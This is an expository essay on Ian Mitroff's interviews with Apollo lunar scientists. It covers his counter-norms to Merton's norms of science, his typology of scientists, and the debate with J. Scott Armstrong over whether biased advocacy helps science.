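# Ian Mitroff's counter-norms of science and the Apollo moon scientists

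## Merton's norms of science and the design of Mitroff's study

Between 1969 and 1972 Ian Mitroff, an engineer by training who worked at the University of Pittsburgh's business school, interviewed about forty of the leading scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks, most of them several times. He concluded that scientists are subject to pairs of opposed norms. They ought to be open, impartial and ready to doubt, but they also ought to guard their results, take sides and hold on to their own theories. The claim was provocative because sociologists had usually treated secrecy, partiality and stubbornness as lapses. Mitroff argued in *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974) that the conflict between the norms "seems necessary for the existence and ultimate rationality of science". He gave the full account in a book published the same year, *The Subjective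 Side of Science*.

In this debate, a norm is a shared standard of how members of a group ought to behave, which may be quite different from how they usually behave. The American sociologist Robert Merton formulated the norms that Mitroff set out to supplement.

### Merton's four norms

Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, took the goal of science to be "the extension of certified knowledge" and asked which rules of conduct serve it. He wrote during the Second World War, when the Nazi government was sorting science into Aryan and non-Aryan, and part of his purpose was to state what such a policy violated. No code of these rules existed, so he inferred them from scientists' habits, from their writings on the scientific spirit, and from their indignation when somebody broke a rule. The rules help research along, but in Merton's view they bind scientists because scientists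 believe them "right and good". He named four:

- Universalism. Scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. Merton's example is the Haber process for making ammonia, the work of a German chemist of Jewish descent: no Nuremberg decree could make it invalid.
- Communism, in the sense of common ownership. A finding belongs to the community, and the discoverer keeps only the credit, as when a law bears Boyle's name. Henry Cavendish, who left important discoveries unpublished, drew admiration for his talent and disapproval for his silence.
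- Disinterestedness. This concerns what the institution rewards and punishes, and leaves private motives alone. A scientist may badly want fame, but rivals can check the result, so faking it is a poor way to become famous. Merton explained the rarity of fraud by this policing and saw no good evidence that scientists are unusually honest people.
- Organized skepticism. Scientists suspend judgment and examine beliefs by evidence and logic, including beliefs that a church or a state treats as sacred.

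Merton knew that scientists break these rules. In 1914, ninety-three German scientists and scholars signed a manifesto supporting their country's war. In the dispute that followed, scientists on both sides violated universalism by accusing the enemy's researchers of dishonesty and incompetence. Merton pointed out that such nationalist bias is disgraceful only to people who already accept universalism as the standard, while others call it patriotism. People who condemn the bias are therefore reaffirming the norm.

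The argument makes Merton's account hard to refute by observing how scientists behave. Even if a hundred scientists were caught hiding data or favouring their friends, this would not refute it so long as their colleagues disapproved. To show that a rival norm exists, a critic has to show that scientists approve of the opposite conduct, or at least expect it of one another. Mitroff's interviews bear on Merton's account mainly because he asked scientists not only how their colleagues behaved but also what they thought of that behaviour.

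### Sociological ambivalence

Mitroff built on an idea that came from Merton himself. In 1963, Merton and the sociologist Elinor Barber described what they called sociological ambivalence, in which a social role carries conflicting norms that pull its holder both ways. They looked for the source of the conflict in the person's position, whereas ambivalence in the ordinary sense is one person's mixed feelings, which someone else in the same position might not share. Sociologists have since applied the idea well beyond science. *More Than the Sum of Multiple Care*, for instance, applies it to people with several caring duties at once.

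Levine (2006), in *Merton's Ambivalence Towards Autonomous Theory*, lists some of Merton's examples of conflicting norms. Scientists feel obliged to publish quickly but also to avoid rushing into print. They are expected to value humility and to take pride in originality. Physicians learn to show sympathy while staying detached. *‘I think it is helpful … I mean it’s not always helpful’*, a study of how doctors diagnose endometriosis, gives another pair of norms, under which physicians should have firm moral commitments but must not pass moral judgment on patients. Nobody can follow both norms in a pair at once, and Merton expected people to alternate between them as the situation changed.

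Merton called the second norm in a pair a counter-norm. It prescribes the opposite of an accepted norm but is itself a norm. As Levine notes, someone who acts against the dominant norm is therefore not necessarily a deviant, because another legitimate expectation may support the act. A researcher who holds back a result for six months may be violating the norm of prompt publication or obeying the norm against haste, and an observer cannot tell which from the behaviour alone.

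Mitroff presented his 1974 paper as support for Merton and Barber, but he extended Merton's work a long way. The pairs of opposing norms that Merton listed for scientists are mild, and each half is respectable. Few people would object to a colleague who is both proud of an idea and modest about it. Mitroff looked for counter-norms to the four central norms of 1942. He argued that if universalism rests on the impersonal character of science, then an opposite norm rests on its personal character. Accepting these counter-norms means accepting, for example, that secrecy can be something a scientist owes to the work.

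### The dispute over the moon's origin

Mitroff wanted to look for such norms in practice among scientists with something at stake, and many lunar scientists in 1969 fit that description. Before the Apollo landings, scientists had three main accounts of the moon's origin.

George Darwin, a son of Charles, proposed the fission account in the late 1870s. It held that the young Earth spun so fast that it threw off part of itself, which became the moon. This explained why the moon has a lower density than the Earth. The moon averages about 3.3 grams per cubic centimetre and the Earth about 5.5, so the moon must have much less iron. If the Earth's iron had already sunk to its core, a moon torn from the outer layers would have little iron. But the Earth and moon together have too little rotational momentum today for the Earth ever to have spun fast enough, unless something later carried the excess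 away.

According to the capture account, the moon formed elsewhere in the solar system, and the Earth's gravity caught it as it passed. This could explain the moon's missing iron, since a body formed elsewhere could have a different density from the Earth's. But the capture itself was hard to explain, because a passing body will normally swing by or crash unless something slows it down at the right moment. In the third account, the two bodies formed side by side from the same cloud of dust and rock. This required neither an unlikely capture nor a rapidly spinning Earth, but it did not explain why two bodies made from the same material should differ so much in iron.

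Until July 1969 the arguments rested on orbits, densities, photographs and readings from a few unmanned probes. With samples, laboratories could compare the chemistry of the moon's rocks with that of the Earth's outer layers. The two ought to be similar if the moon had once been part of those layers, whereas a moon captured from far away might well have a different mix of elements. Radioactive dating would give the rocks' ages, and their minerals would show whether they had ever been molten, which bore on a related dispute over whether the moon had always been cold.

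The samples were an imperfect test of the three accounts of the moon's origin. They came from a few sites on the surface, so scientists had to infer the composition of the whole moon, and each account could be adjusted somewhat to fit the results. A defender of capture who found that the moon's chemistry resembled Earth's, for example, could suppose that the moon had formed nearby. A scientist who kept an old hypothesis after seeing the rocks was therefore not necessarily being stubborn. The samples confirmed none of the three accounts, and by the mid-1980s most specialists had adopted a different one, in which a large body struck the young Earth and the debris gathered into the moon.

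Scientists had published elaborate theories of the moon for years before they had any samples of it, and the samples then arrived on a public timetable. These conditions were close to ideal for studying scientific belief. In *Are Moon Scientists More Interesting Than Moon Rocks?*, a review of Mitroff's book, Griffith called the project "the first primitive before-after experiment in epistemology".

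### Sample, rounds and instruments

Mitroff mainly wanted to know whether he could identify scientists who were strongly committed to a hypothesis about the moon before Apollo 11 and who then proved reluctant to give it up whatever the data showed. Commitment here means an intellectual and emotional attachment that makes a hypothesis hard to abandon. Mitroff reports in *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research* that he interviewed each scientist four times: between Apollo 11 and 12, between 12 and 14, between 14 and 15, and between 15 and 16. (Apollo 13 never landed on the moon.) NASA paid for part of the work.

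Mitroff chose elite scientists for his study. The archive of the interviews includes the Nobel laureate Harold Urey, the astronomer Thomas Gold and the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, though Mitroff quoted his interviewees under letters, as Scientist A, Scientist B and so on. Scientists of this standing strongly influence how a field develops, but they are a poor guide to the average researcher. The field was also unusual, and one interviewee warned that lunar physics was not typical of science because theorists had dominated it while nobody could do experiments on the moon.

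The interviews ranged widely, and Mitroff added several more structured instruments. He asked the scientists which of their colleagues were most committed to their "pet hypotheses" and least likely to change their views because of the Apollo data. He also asked what they thought of such behaviour and of commitment as an idea, according to *Scientific norms and counter-norms* (Gilmore, 2023), lecture notes that quote the 1974 paper at length. These last two questions matter most for the dispute with Merton because they were about whether the scientists approved.

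After the first round, Mitroff picked five scientists, including the three whom their peers had repeatedly named. The whole sample then rated these five and themselves on a semantic differential, a set of ten seven-point scales between opposite adjectives such as biased and impartial, or rigid and flexible. Mitroff also used the scales in a classification of types of scientist that the interviewees had suggested. Both the nominations and the ratings measure reputation, so colleagues could regard a scientist as biased for being abrasive at conferences as well as for refusing to look at evidence.

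The scientists also estimated, at several points during the missions, how probable each of the competing lunar hypotheses was. *On Evaluating the Scientific Contribution of the Apollo Moon Missions* uses information theory to turn the changes in these estimates into a measure of what the programme had achieved. The basic quantity is entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that a person gives to hypothesis i. For example, a hypothetical scientist who gives fission, capture and joint formation one third each has an entropy of about 1.58 bits. If she later gives capture 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, her entropy falls to about 0.92 bits, which means she has lost 0.66 bits of uncertainty. If she then moved the 0.8 from capture to fission, her entropy would stay at 0.92 bits even though she had changed her mind, so studying changes of mind requires comparing the estimates hypothesis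 by hypothesis.

### What the archive adds

Mitroff gave his tapes and papers to the American Institute of Physics, which holds them as *Ian I. Mitroff interviews with lunar scientists, 1969-1972*. The recording dates in the catalogue fit the four rounds of his design only loosely. The earliest is 25 November 1969, the day after Apollo 12 returned, and the last is 5 July 1972, more than two months after Apollo 16. Mitroff wrote only that he "generally" worked between missions, and the first interviews may still have taken place before anyone knew much about the Apollo 12 rocks.

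More seriously, the starting date weakened the "before" part of Griffith's "before-after experiment", because the Apollo 11 samples had by then been on Earth for four months. If the catalogue is complete, Mitroff recorded nobody's views before the first rocks arrived, and what he learned about earlier commitment came from memory, publications and reputation.

Sources also differ on the number of scientists in the study. The abstract of the 1974 paper gives 42, the American Institute of Physics gives 43, and Mitroff elsewhere wrote "over 40". The archive holds 45 questionnaire folders for the second round, 43 each for the third and fourth, and none for the first. Since 42 names appear in all three sets, Mitroff may have reached 42 by counting only the people who answered every time.

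The number of interviews is harder to reconcile. The archive's description credits Mitroff with 271, but four rounds with 42 people make 168, and with 43 people 172. He also taped nine psychologists in September and October 1971, for a project labelled "Small Comparison Study" on a folder, but they are too few to explain the difference. The figure of 271 is most likely a count of the folders of recordings, which are numbered up to 271. A single conversation often fills several folders, and some folders hold seminars or conference sessions.

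Even 168 interviews may be too high a count. John Wood and Ursula Marvin both have questionnaires in all three later rounds, but their recordings begin only in February 1971, so either some early tapes are missing or not everyone was interviewed four times. There is less doubt about the total length of the recordings, since Mitroff already reported more than 220 hours of tape in *The Myth of Objectivity*, two years into the project.

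## Mitroff's findings and his list of counter-norms

The conversations Mitroff taped were often heated. He reported that the scientists could not discuss the evidence for a theory of the moon without also reacting, sometimes viciously, to the people who had proposed it. The scientists talked a great deal about commitment, using the word in three senses.

### Three senses of commitment

In the passage of the 1974 paper that Gilmore quotes, intellectual commitment means that a scientist's observations depend on theory. Mitroff's interviewees felt strongly that nobody can make any observation without presupposing some theory. For example, a geologist who finds tiny glass beads in lunar soil may look first for signs of a meteorite impact or of a volcanic eruption, depending on what she already believes about the moon. Affective commitment is emotional attachment to an idea. The interviewees also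 spoke of the deep personal commitment (roughly, dedication to the work) that science as a whole demands.

Only affective commitment clearly conflicts with Merton's norms. The geologist can accept that her expectations shape what she notices and still drop them when the chemical evidence contradicts them. Someone else can spend twenty years studying the origin of the moon without caring which explanation turns out to be right. So a scientist who told Mitroff that good research needs commitment may have meant something Merton would have endorsed. The remark supports a counter-norm only if the scientist meant attachment to a particular hypothesis.

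### Three types of scientist

During the first round, several interviewees independently suggested to Mitroff that scientists fell into a few sharply different kinds. He put the idea to the others, who largely accepted it and largely agreed on which colleagues best represented each kind. The kinds differed mainly in how far a scientist would go beyond the available data.

Type I scientists excelled at building broad theories from incomplete data, though they were often fine experimenters too. Type II scientists did competent experiments and some modest theorizing. Type III scientists gathered data, often for its own sake, and extrapolated only with extreme caution. They tended to dismiss speculation as "finger-painting in the sky", and some colleagues dismissed them as "super-technicians with a Ph.D." Mitroff later divided each type in two, but he presented his ratings using the original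 three.

Of the five scientists whom the sample rated, the three whom their peers had named as most committed to their hypotheses represented Type I. The others were one Type II scientist and one Type III scientist, whom the interviewees considered typical of the lunar programme. Mitroff then turned the average scores into words. An average within half a point of either end of a scale became "extremely", the next full point "markedly" and the next "moderately", while averages around the midpoint became "neither or both". Six of the ten scales came out like this:

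| Scale | Three Type I scientists | Type II scientist | The raters themselves | Type III scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased–impartial | Two markedly biased, one moderately biased | Neither or both | Moderately impartial | Neither or both |
| Rigid–flexible | Two moderately rigid, one neither or both | Moderately flexible | Markedly flexible | Moderately rigid |
| Brilliant–dull | One extremely brilliant, two markedly brilliant | Markedly brilliant | Neither | Neither |
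| Creative–unimaginative | One extremely creative, two markedly creative | Markedly creative | Moderately creative | Neither |
| Generalist–specialist | Two markedly generalist, one moderately generalist | Moderately generalist | Moderately generalist | Markedly specialist |
| Vague–precise | Two moderately precise, one neither or both | Markedly precise | Moderately precise | Markedly precise |

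Mitroff interpreted these profiles using a distinction from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, between normal science, in which researchers solve problems within a framework they all accept, and the rare revolutions that overthrow the framework. Mitroff matched the Type I scientists with Kuhn's great scientists and the Type III scientist with the normal ones. He concluded that the people who produce bold ideas most easily are also the most likely to cling to them.

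The scores for bias fit this conclusion better than the scores for rigidity. Colleagues rated the Type III scientist about as rigid as two of the theorists and put the remaining theorist in the middle.

The raters also considered themselves more impartial and more flexible than any of the five colleagues. Some of this is probably vanity, but people usually flatter themselves with qualities they approve of. In their interviews, nearly all the scientists had laughed at the idea of an unbiased observer. They still claimed impartiality for themselves, which fits Merton's account rather well.

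The differences between the average scores were statistically significant (p < 0.001). If the raters had seen no difference between the people they were rating, gaps this large would have appeared by chance less than once in a thousand such exercises. This is good evidence that the raters agreed about five individuals, but it does not establish that three types exist in science at large. Types II and III had one representative each, and whatever distinguished those two scientists may have been personal. Mitroff would have needed many scientists of each type to solve this problem, and adding more raters would not have helped.

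The exercise was also partly circular. The same group suggested the types, named the people who fitted them best and then rated those people on scales such as speculative–analytical, which restate the definitions. Mitroff accepted that passing this test did not prove the classification correct. He defended the size of his sample, arguing that philosophers made universal claims about science from a sample of zero scientists, so he would generalize from slightly more than forty. However, the relevant sample size for the types is five.

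A follow-up study, *On the Psychology of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1977), added two personality tests, the Leary Adjective Check List and the Rotter Incomplete Sentence Blank, and again found sharp differences among a few types. Mitroff's book contains another classification, based on Carl Jung's psychology. *Ian S. Mitroff* (2010), a reader's summary of the book, lists its four types as the hard experimentalist, the abstract theorizer, the intuitive synthesizer and the humanist scientist. Because these classifications variously have three, four and six types, it seems safest to treat the types as convenient labels for regions of a continuum.

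Over three years, the scientists in Mitroff's sample saw almost no change in the three Type I scientists' positions on the hypotheses that colleagues had long associated with them, even though rocks from several landings had arrived by then. But the raters had named these three as the least likely to change and may have overlooked small concessions.

Colleagues disagreed about whether to admire them. One interviewee put all three on "the lunatic fringe", while another called them "the creative vanguard of the profession". Most of the scientists accepted that science needs different types of scientist, but a fair number would have been happy to see the most extreme Type I scientists leave science.

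### Measuring changes of belief

Mitroff could rely on the scientists' own probability estimates as well as on reputation. He and Richard Mason analysed the estimates in *On Evaluating the Scientific Contribution of the Apollo Moon Missions*.

Some changes of mind leave entropy unchanged, such as when a scientist who gave capture a probability of 0.8 and fission 0.1 swaps the two numbers. The economist Henri Theil, whom Mitroff cited, used a measure that captures the swap: I = Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/pᵢ), where pᵢ is the old probability of hypothesis i and qᵢ is the new one. I is zero if no probability changes. If joint formation stays at 0.1, the swap gives I = (0.8 × 3) − (0.1 × 3) = 2.1 bits.

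Neither measure shows why a scientist's confidence changed or whether the change was justified. A scientist whose estimates stay the same after a mission scores zero whether she ignored the new data or the data fitted every account equally well. Mitroff and Mason's conclusions were mostly about evaluation. They argued that large scientific programmes are hard to assess and that physical and social scientists need to work together on better tools. They also wrote that "irrational" factors play a tremendous role in reaching scientific objectivity, but relied on the wider study for this claim.

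### The sources of the list

A field can contain opposite standards simply because different people hold them, as when some scientists prize speculation and others despise it. Mitroff used this point to amend Kuhn, who he thought exaggerated how far communication breaks down in a revolution. A field always includes some people who want upheaval, others who want continuity, and many in between. Sociological ambivalence, however, pulls the same person toward both standards. To support Merton and Elinor Barber, Mitroff therefore needed opposed standards that could bind any scientist. The 1974 paper lists six pairs in a table titled "A Tentative List of Norms and Counternorms".

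Mitroff quoted Merton and two other sociologists, Bernard Barber and Norman Storer, for the conventional norms. Many of the counter-norms came from Robert Boguslaw, a sociologist whose 1968 formulations reverse several of Merton's norms, sometimes keeping Merton's wording.

The underlying idea came from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who argued in 1958 that science is thoroughly personal and ought to be. Many philosophers followed Hans Reichenbach in separating discovery from justification, which allowed a scientist to arrive at an idea by any personal route as long as the testing was impersonal. Mitroff sided with Polanyi and held that personal factors govern the testing of ideas as much as their discovery. The counter-norms depend on this claim, since most of them concern how scientists judge and defend results they already have.

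### The six pairs

Mitroff's first counter-norm, faith in both rationality and nonrationality, broadens the norm of faith in rationality more than it opposes it. He referred to the psychologist Charles Tart, who in 1972 proposed doing science in altered states of consciousness. A less extreme example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said he got the idea of benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. A scientist who follows this counter-norm takes such an idea seriously enough to test it.

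Emotional neutrality and emotional commitment are more clearly opposed, although Mitroff presented both as means to rationality. The usual argument for neutrality is that a detached scientist will notice when the evidence goes against an idea. In *Norms and ideology in science* (1976), the British sociologist Michael Mulkay summarizes the opposing argument from the interviews, which is that without a strong and even "unreasonable" commitment to their ideas, researchers could not finish long projects or bear the disappointments. Someone who spends eight years building an instrument to detect something most colleagues think is not there probably needs that kind of commitment, though dedication to the work might be enough without attachment to a particular answer.

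The other four counter-norms invert Merton's own norms.

**Particularism.** Under particularism, unlike universalism, it matters a great deal who makes a claim, and scientists give the work of some colleagues priority over that of others. A researcher with forty new papers on her topic and time to read ten will probably start with the laboratories she trusts and may never open a paper from an unknown one. According to Mulkay, particularism saves time and effort, speeds up research and gives more weight to the judgment of abler or more experienced scientists.

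This defence justifies little more than considering past reliability. A laboratory's record is some evidence about its next result, but its director's nationality is not. Mitroff's definition covers both, because it refers broadly to the scientist's "social and psychological characteristics". Mulkay also notes that recognition favours scientists at elite universities whatever the quality of their work, so the shortcut can reward status as well as ability. Another difficulty is that the definition only describes how scientists treat claims, whereas Mitroff phrased the counter-norms to Merton's other three norms as duties or expectations.

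**Solitariness**, which Boguslaw called "miserism", gives scientists protective control over what happens to their discoveries. On Mitroff's account, it makes secrecy "a necessary moral act". For example, a laboratory that gets an unexpected age for a moon rock might tell no one for three months while it repeats the measurement on fresh fragments. This would violate Merton's norm of communism, under which findings are common property, but follow the norm of solitariness.

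According to Mulkay, Mitroff thought that secrecy lets scientists check a result without losing credit for it and avoids disruptive disputes over priority. Mitroff thought even attempted theft was useful, because it confirms to the victims that their work is important and spurs them on. The argument about checking is the most convincing, but it justifies only a delay, so it would not excuse Henry Cavendish's silence. The argument about priority is weaker, because secrecy can also cause such disputes. Isaac Newton kept his version of the calculus largely to himself for years, Gottfried Leibniz published his own first, and the quarrel over credit was long and bitter.

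**Interestedness**, which is easily mistaken for selfishness, is the counter-norm that scientists should satisfy their own interest in prestige and rewarding work by serving a narrow group, such as an "invisible college" (an informal network of specialists who exchange results and drafts). Under the norm of disinterestedness, they should satisfy the same interest by serving science as a whole. An isotope chemist on a committee that distributes moon samples would follow the counter-norm by arguing for the isotope laboratories, and her close colleagues would feel let down if she did not.

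In the table, the only benefit to science that Mitroff named was the motive such loyalty supplies. It may also help science by letting a few dozen specialists recognize and reward difficult work that other scientists cannot follow. But the isotope laboratories may not be the best place for the samples.

**Organized dogmatism.** Organized skepticism requires scientists to doubt all findings, including their own, whereas organized dogmatism requires them to believe in their own "with utter conviction" and doubt everyone else's as hard as they can. Mitroff added a sardonic rule from Boguslaw that scientists should identify the earlier work they build on clearly enough for others to be blamed for its faults, while taking any credit themselves. A dogmatic geochemist who sees a result that contradicts hers will suspect contamination in the other laboratory long before suspecting it in her own.

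Mitroff saw this as partly protective. *Peer Review at the NSF* (Mitroff and Chubin, 1993) reports that most of the moon scientists thought theories need partisan advocates or they may be abandoned too early. Mitroff also believed that science advances when scientists test their discoveries against one another's. If forty scientists each defend a different theory and attack the rest, every theory still faces thirty-nine critics, even though nobody is self-critical. This no longer holds if most of the field shares the same theory, or if the critics cannot get the samples they need.

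### The longer list in the book

Mitroff's book covers more norms than the paper does. The summary in *Ian S. Mitroff* lists eleven, six of which are not in the paper's table: individualism (resisting authority), impartiality (caring about knowledge but not its consequences), suspension of judgment, absence of bias, group loyalty and freedom of investigation. The summary does not list organized skepticism by name, though suspension of judgment covers part of it.

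The longer list adds less than its length suggests, because emotional neutrality, suspension of judgment and absence of bias overlap heavily. Group loyalty is a more interesting addition, because the book lists it as a conventional norm, while the paper lists loyalty to one's own specialty as a counter-norm. The same act of loyalty could therefore follow either the norm or the counter-norm, depending on whether the group is the whole profession or a small part of it.

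### How the norms restrain each other

Mitroff concluded that each norm restrains its opposite and that if any were unrestrained, "science would probably collapse". Solitariness, for example, keeps scientists from swamping one another with unchecked results by sharing everything immediately, while communism lets them build on one another's work. Mitroff did not want the counter-norms to replace the conventional norms, but he doubted that science as we know it could have arisen from universalism, disinterestedness and communism alone.

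Mitroff's interviews cannot establish that science needs both sets of norms, because he studied a field in which scientists voiced both and he had no field with only one set for comparison. His list also contains no rule for choosing between a norm and its opposite in a particular case. Scientists in the laboratory with the puzzling moon rock have a duty to publish and a duty to wait, but they cannot use the list to decide whether three months is too long to wait.

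## Does biased advocacy help science?

Partisanship drew more criticism than any other conduct Mitroff defended. In this dispute, an advocate does research to support one favoured hypothesis and presents the evidence to its advantage. Mitroff based much of his case for advocacy on what the moon scientists told him.

### The scientists' reasons

Some of the scientists Mitroff interviewed thought that difficult projects need commitment. One of them, Scientist B, said that collecting data on the moon meant fighting bureaucracy as well as physical obstacles. Scientist B added that theorists need commitment to a theory, but that experimentalists can do good work without it.

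Scientist A gave a different reason, which was that scientists can sift the evidence properly only if somebody argues each side. Without bias, Scientist A said, "a lot of the sides of the argument would never be presented".

Others talked about getting attention. Scientist C said that nobody listens to neutral statements, so scientists say stronger things in public than they believe. Scientist D recommended being outrageous, but not so outrageous that colleagues would dismiss you as a crackpot. The argument about attention seems weaker than Scientist A's, because exaggeration gains attention only while other people hold back. Once everyone exaggerates, listeners discount whatever they hear, and a scientist who states her real confidence sounds unsure.

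The interviewees distinguished partisanship from cheating. Scientist B said that a good scientist looks for ways to defend a theory but will change it if most of the evidence is against it, and does not consciously falsify anything. But Scientist B admitted that scientists unconsciously give less weight to data that count against them. Because the distinction depends on intention, it is hard for anyone else to enforce. For example, if a geochemist leaves two awkward measurements out of a graph, a reader who learns of the omission cannot tell whether she was hiding them or thought the samples were contaminated.

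Mitroff granted that many of these reasons might be "nothing more than outright rationalizations". He thought them worth studying anyway, because even rationalizations reveal the rules scientists work by. That may be so, but a rule scientists follow can still be bad for science. His argument also depended on objectivity emerging from conflict between partisans. He had outlined some ways this might happen, but had yet to show in detail how it would.

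### Armstrong's alternative

J. Scott Armstrong of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School attacked the version of this argument in Mitroff's 1972 article *The Myth of Objectivity*. Armstrong's *Advocacy and Objectivity in Science* (1979) compared three research strategies. A researcher who uses induction collects data without a prior hypothesis. An advocate has one dominant hypothesis and usually tests it against a null hypothesis, often one that nobody believes. For example, Armstrong described economists who refute the idea that car purchases have nothing to do with buyers' incomes. Under the third strategy, multiple hypotheses, the economists would test their idea against a serious rival, such as the hypothesis that spending on cars rises in exact proportion to income.

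The third strategy goes back to an 1890 paper by the geologist Thomas Chamberlin, who wanted researchers to treat all the leading hypotheses as their own. Armstrong ranked it joint first for both objectivity and efficiency. He ranked induction as objective but inefficient, and advocacy as efficient but biased. These rankings were hypotheses. Most of the evidence he found concerned objectivity, so he had little support for the efficiency ranking.

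Armstrong and three assistants coded 120 empirical papers from the journal *Management Science* by research strategy. At least three coders agreed on 80 of the papers, of which 64% used advocacy, 22% multiple hypotheses and 14% induction. Single-hypothesis papers were therefore common, but a researcher can test one hypothesis against a null without caring much whether it survives. Mitroff's advocates were emotionally attached to their theories, an attachment that a coder could not detect from a paper's design.

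Armstrong's evidence that advocacy harms objectivity came largely from psychology. In a task devised by Peter Wason, people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule that produced them by proposing other triples and hearing whether each one fits. The rule is that the numbers increase. Someone who guesses "even numbers rising by two" will typically try 8-10-12, then 20-22-24, and become more confident with each yes. Trying 1-2-3 would expose the mistake. When Michael Mahoney and Bobby DeMonbreun gave the problem to psychologists and physical scientists, only about 10% of the scientists' experiments sought evidence against their own hypotheses.

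Even an arbitrary guess can bias later judgment. In an experiment by D. G. Pruitt, people judged whether a sequence of lights was mostly red or mostly green. Those who picked an answer beforehand, with no information, needed more contrary evidence to change their minds. But in a similar experiment by Nathan Brody, people who tabulated the results with pencil and paper adjusted their beliefs without trouble. Good records may therefore reduce the harm from bias without requiring anyone to be neutral.

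Mitroff could accept nearly all of this, since he claimed only that partisans reason well as a community, not that each does so alone. To answer him, Armstrong needed evidence about how scientists respond to each other's work, and he found some in an experiment on journal referees.

### Mahoney's referees

For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney sent a short manuscript to 75 guest reviewers of a journal that promoted behaviourist psychology. The manuscript described a fictitious experiment on whether rewarding children for solving puzzles makes them less interested in puzzles once the rewards stop. Behaviourists generally denied that rewards have this effect. All the referees read the same introduction and methods, but he varied the results and, for some groups, added a discussion that interpreted mixed results for or against the behaviourist view. He received 67 reviews.

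The manuscript also mistakenly reported dividing eight children in a way that required a multiple of three. This error gave Mahoney another measure of how carefully people had read it.

| Version of the manuscript | Rating of methods (0–6) | Recommendation (0–6) | Referees who noticed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results supporting behaviourism | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Results against behaviourism | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
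| No results included | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Mixed results, favourable discussion | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Mixed results, unfavourable discussion | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

In Mahoney's study, referees rated identical methods much lower when the results went against their school. Armstrong took this to mean that ideas do not compete fairly, because journals tend to choose referees who hold the dominant view. But Mahoney's groups were small, and papers with mixed results fared worst, even when the discussion section favored the referee's school, so some of the apparent partisanship may be impatience with untidy data.

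The last column also gives Mitroff some support. Referees who disliked the results caught the error almost three times as often as referees who liked them. Partisans seem to be excellent critics of the other side. But this helps science only if papers go to referees from both sides, and Mahoney's referees all came from one side.

EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarizes a larger trial that found a related bias. Emerson and colleagues had 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals assess a report that either found a difference between treatments or found none. The reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version, gave its methods higher scores and detected more errors in the version that found no difference. However, they favoured positive findings in general, not necessarily a theory of their own. A clash between rival schools would not obviously correct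 a preference that both share.

### The man who did not exist

Armstrong then wrote a satire, *Advocacy as a Scientific Strategy* (1980), which used the methods of advocacy to "prove" that Ian Mitroff did not exist and that a committee had invented him. Leapman's *Times* article *Dr Fox* quotes part of the proof, which claimed that the evidence for Mitroff's existence lacked suitable controls and that the people who reported sightings of him were biased and had not disclosed their methods. Mitroff replied in the journal that had published Armstrong's satire.

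In *Objective versus Advocacy Models of Scientific Enterprise*, Cotton (1982) admitted to believing Armstrong's hoax. Cotton concluded that scientists may be advocates while they do their research but must report it impartially, because readers have to rely on what an author tells them.

This is a useful compromise, and stricter than the moon scientists' rule against cheating. It would forbid Scientist C's habit of claiming more in public than one believes. But it assumes that bias in the research won't affect the published report. Armstrong cited studies in which researchers' calculation errors tended to favour their own hypotheses, and an honest author who doesn't notice such errors will report them as results. Bias may also keep a researcher from thinking of an experiment that might have refuted her hypothesis, which leaves her with no contrary result to report.

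Boal and Willis continued the dispute in a note. They thought a subjective approach would give each theory a fuller hearing. Armstrong answered in *The Importance of Objectivity and Falsification in Management Science* (1983) that recent research falsified this conclusion. He agreed that scientists face a choice between advancing their careers and advancing science. He satirically advised ambitious scientists to avoid important problems, surprising results, simple methods, full disclosure and clear writing, and never to challenge existing beliefs.

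The last item matters most for Mitroff's argument. If journals and universities mainly reward people who defend the accepted view, advocates will mostly take that side, and Scientist A's two-sided argument will not happen. But the advice fits the moon scientists poorly, since the most prominent theorists among them had made their names with provocative ideas.

### Eminence as evidence

Armstrong read the 1972 article as showing that the most prestigious scientists were biased advocates. This does not show that advocacy made them successful, because Mitroff interviewed people who had already succeeded. His interviews left out scientists whose careers had ended because of their attachment to a bad theory.

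As an invented example, suppose 900 of 1,000 young researchers are strongly committed to a hypothesis and 100 are not. If 36 of the committed researchers and 6 of the others become eminent, a sociologist who interviews the 42 eminent ones will find that 86% are committed, even though commitment lowered a researcher's chance of eminence from 6% to 4%.

Mitroff chose the three Type I scientists partly for their reputation for commitment, a criterion that an equally brilliant theorist who changed her mind easily would not have met. Their cases therefore cannot show how often brilliance and stubbornness go together. Success may also produce commitment, since a scientist who is famous for a theory has more to lose by abandoning it. Even if advocacy helped these three scientists' careers, it may not have helped lunar science.

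### Dividing the work

Scientist A argues that a field needs people on both sides. This argument does not depend on the careers of eminent people, and a little arithmetic can test it. Suppose that hypothesis A has a 70% chance of being true, hypothesis B has a 30% chance, and exactly one of them is true. Suppose also that each person working on the true hypothesis has an independent 20% chance of establishing it, so n people will establish it with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

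If all ten researchers in the field work on A, the chance of success is 0.7 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 0.62. If seven work on A and three on B, it is 0.7 × (1 − 0.8⁷) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.8³), or about 0.70, the highest of any split. The tenth person on A adds less than 0.02 to the chance of success, because nine others are already working on it, while the first person on B adds 0.06.

So it is useful to have people working on the less likely hypothesis. But the three who work on B don't have to believe it. They can all agree that A is more likely, work on B because somebody should, and report honestly what they find. A funding agency could arrange this, or ten colleagues could agree on it among themselves.

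Bias could produce the same split, but only by luck. If eight researchers became attached to B and two to A, the chance of success would be about 0.50, lower than if everyone had worked on A. The calculation also assumes that the whole field accepts the right answer once somebody establishes it, but committed opponents might refuse.

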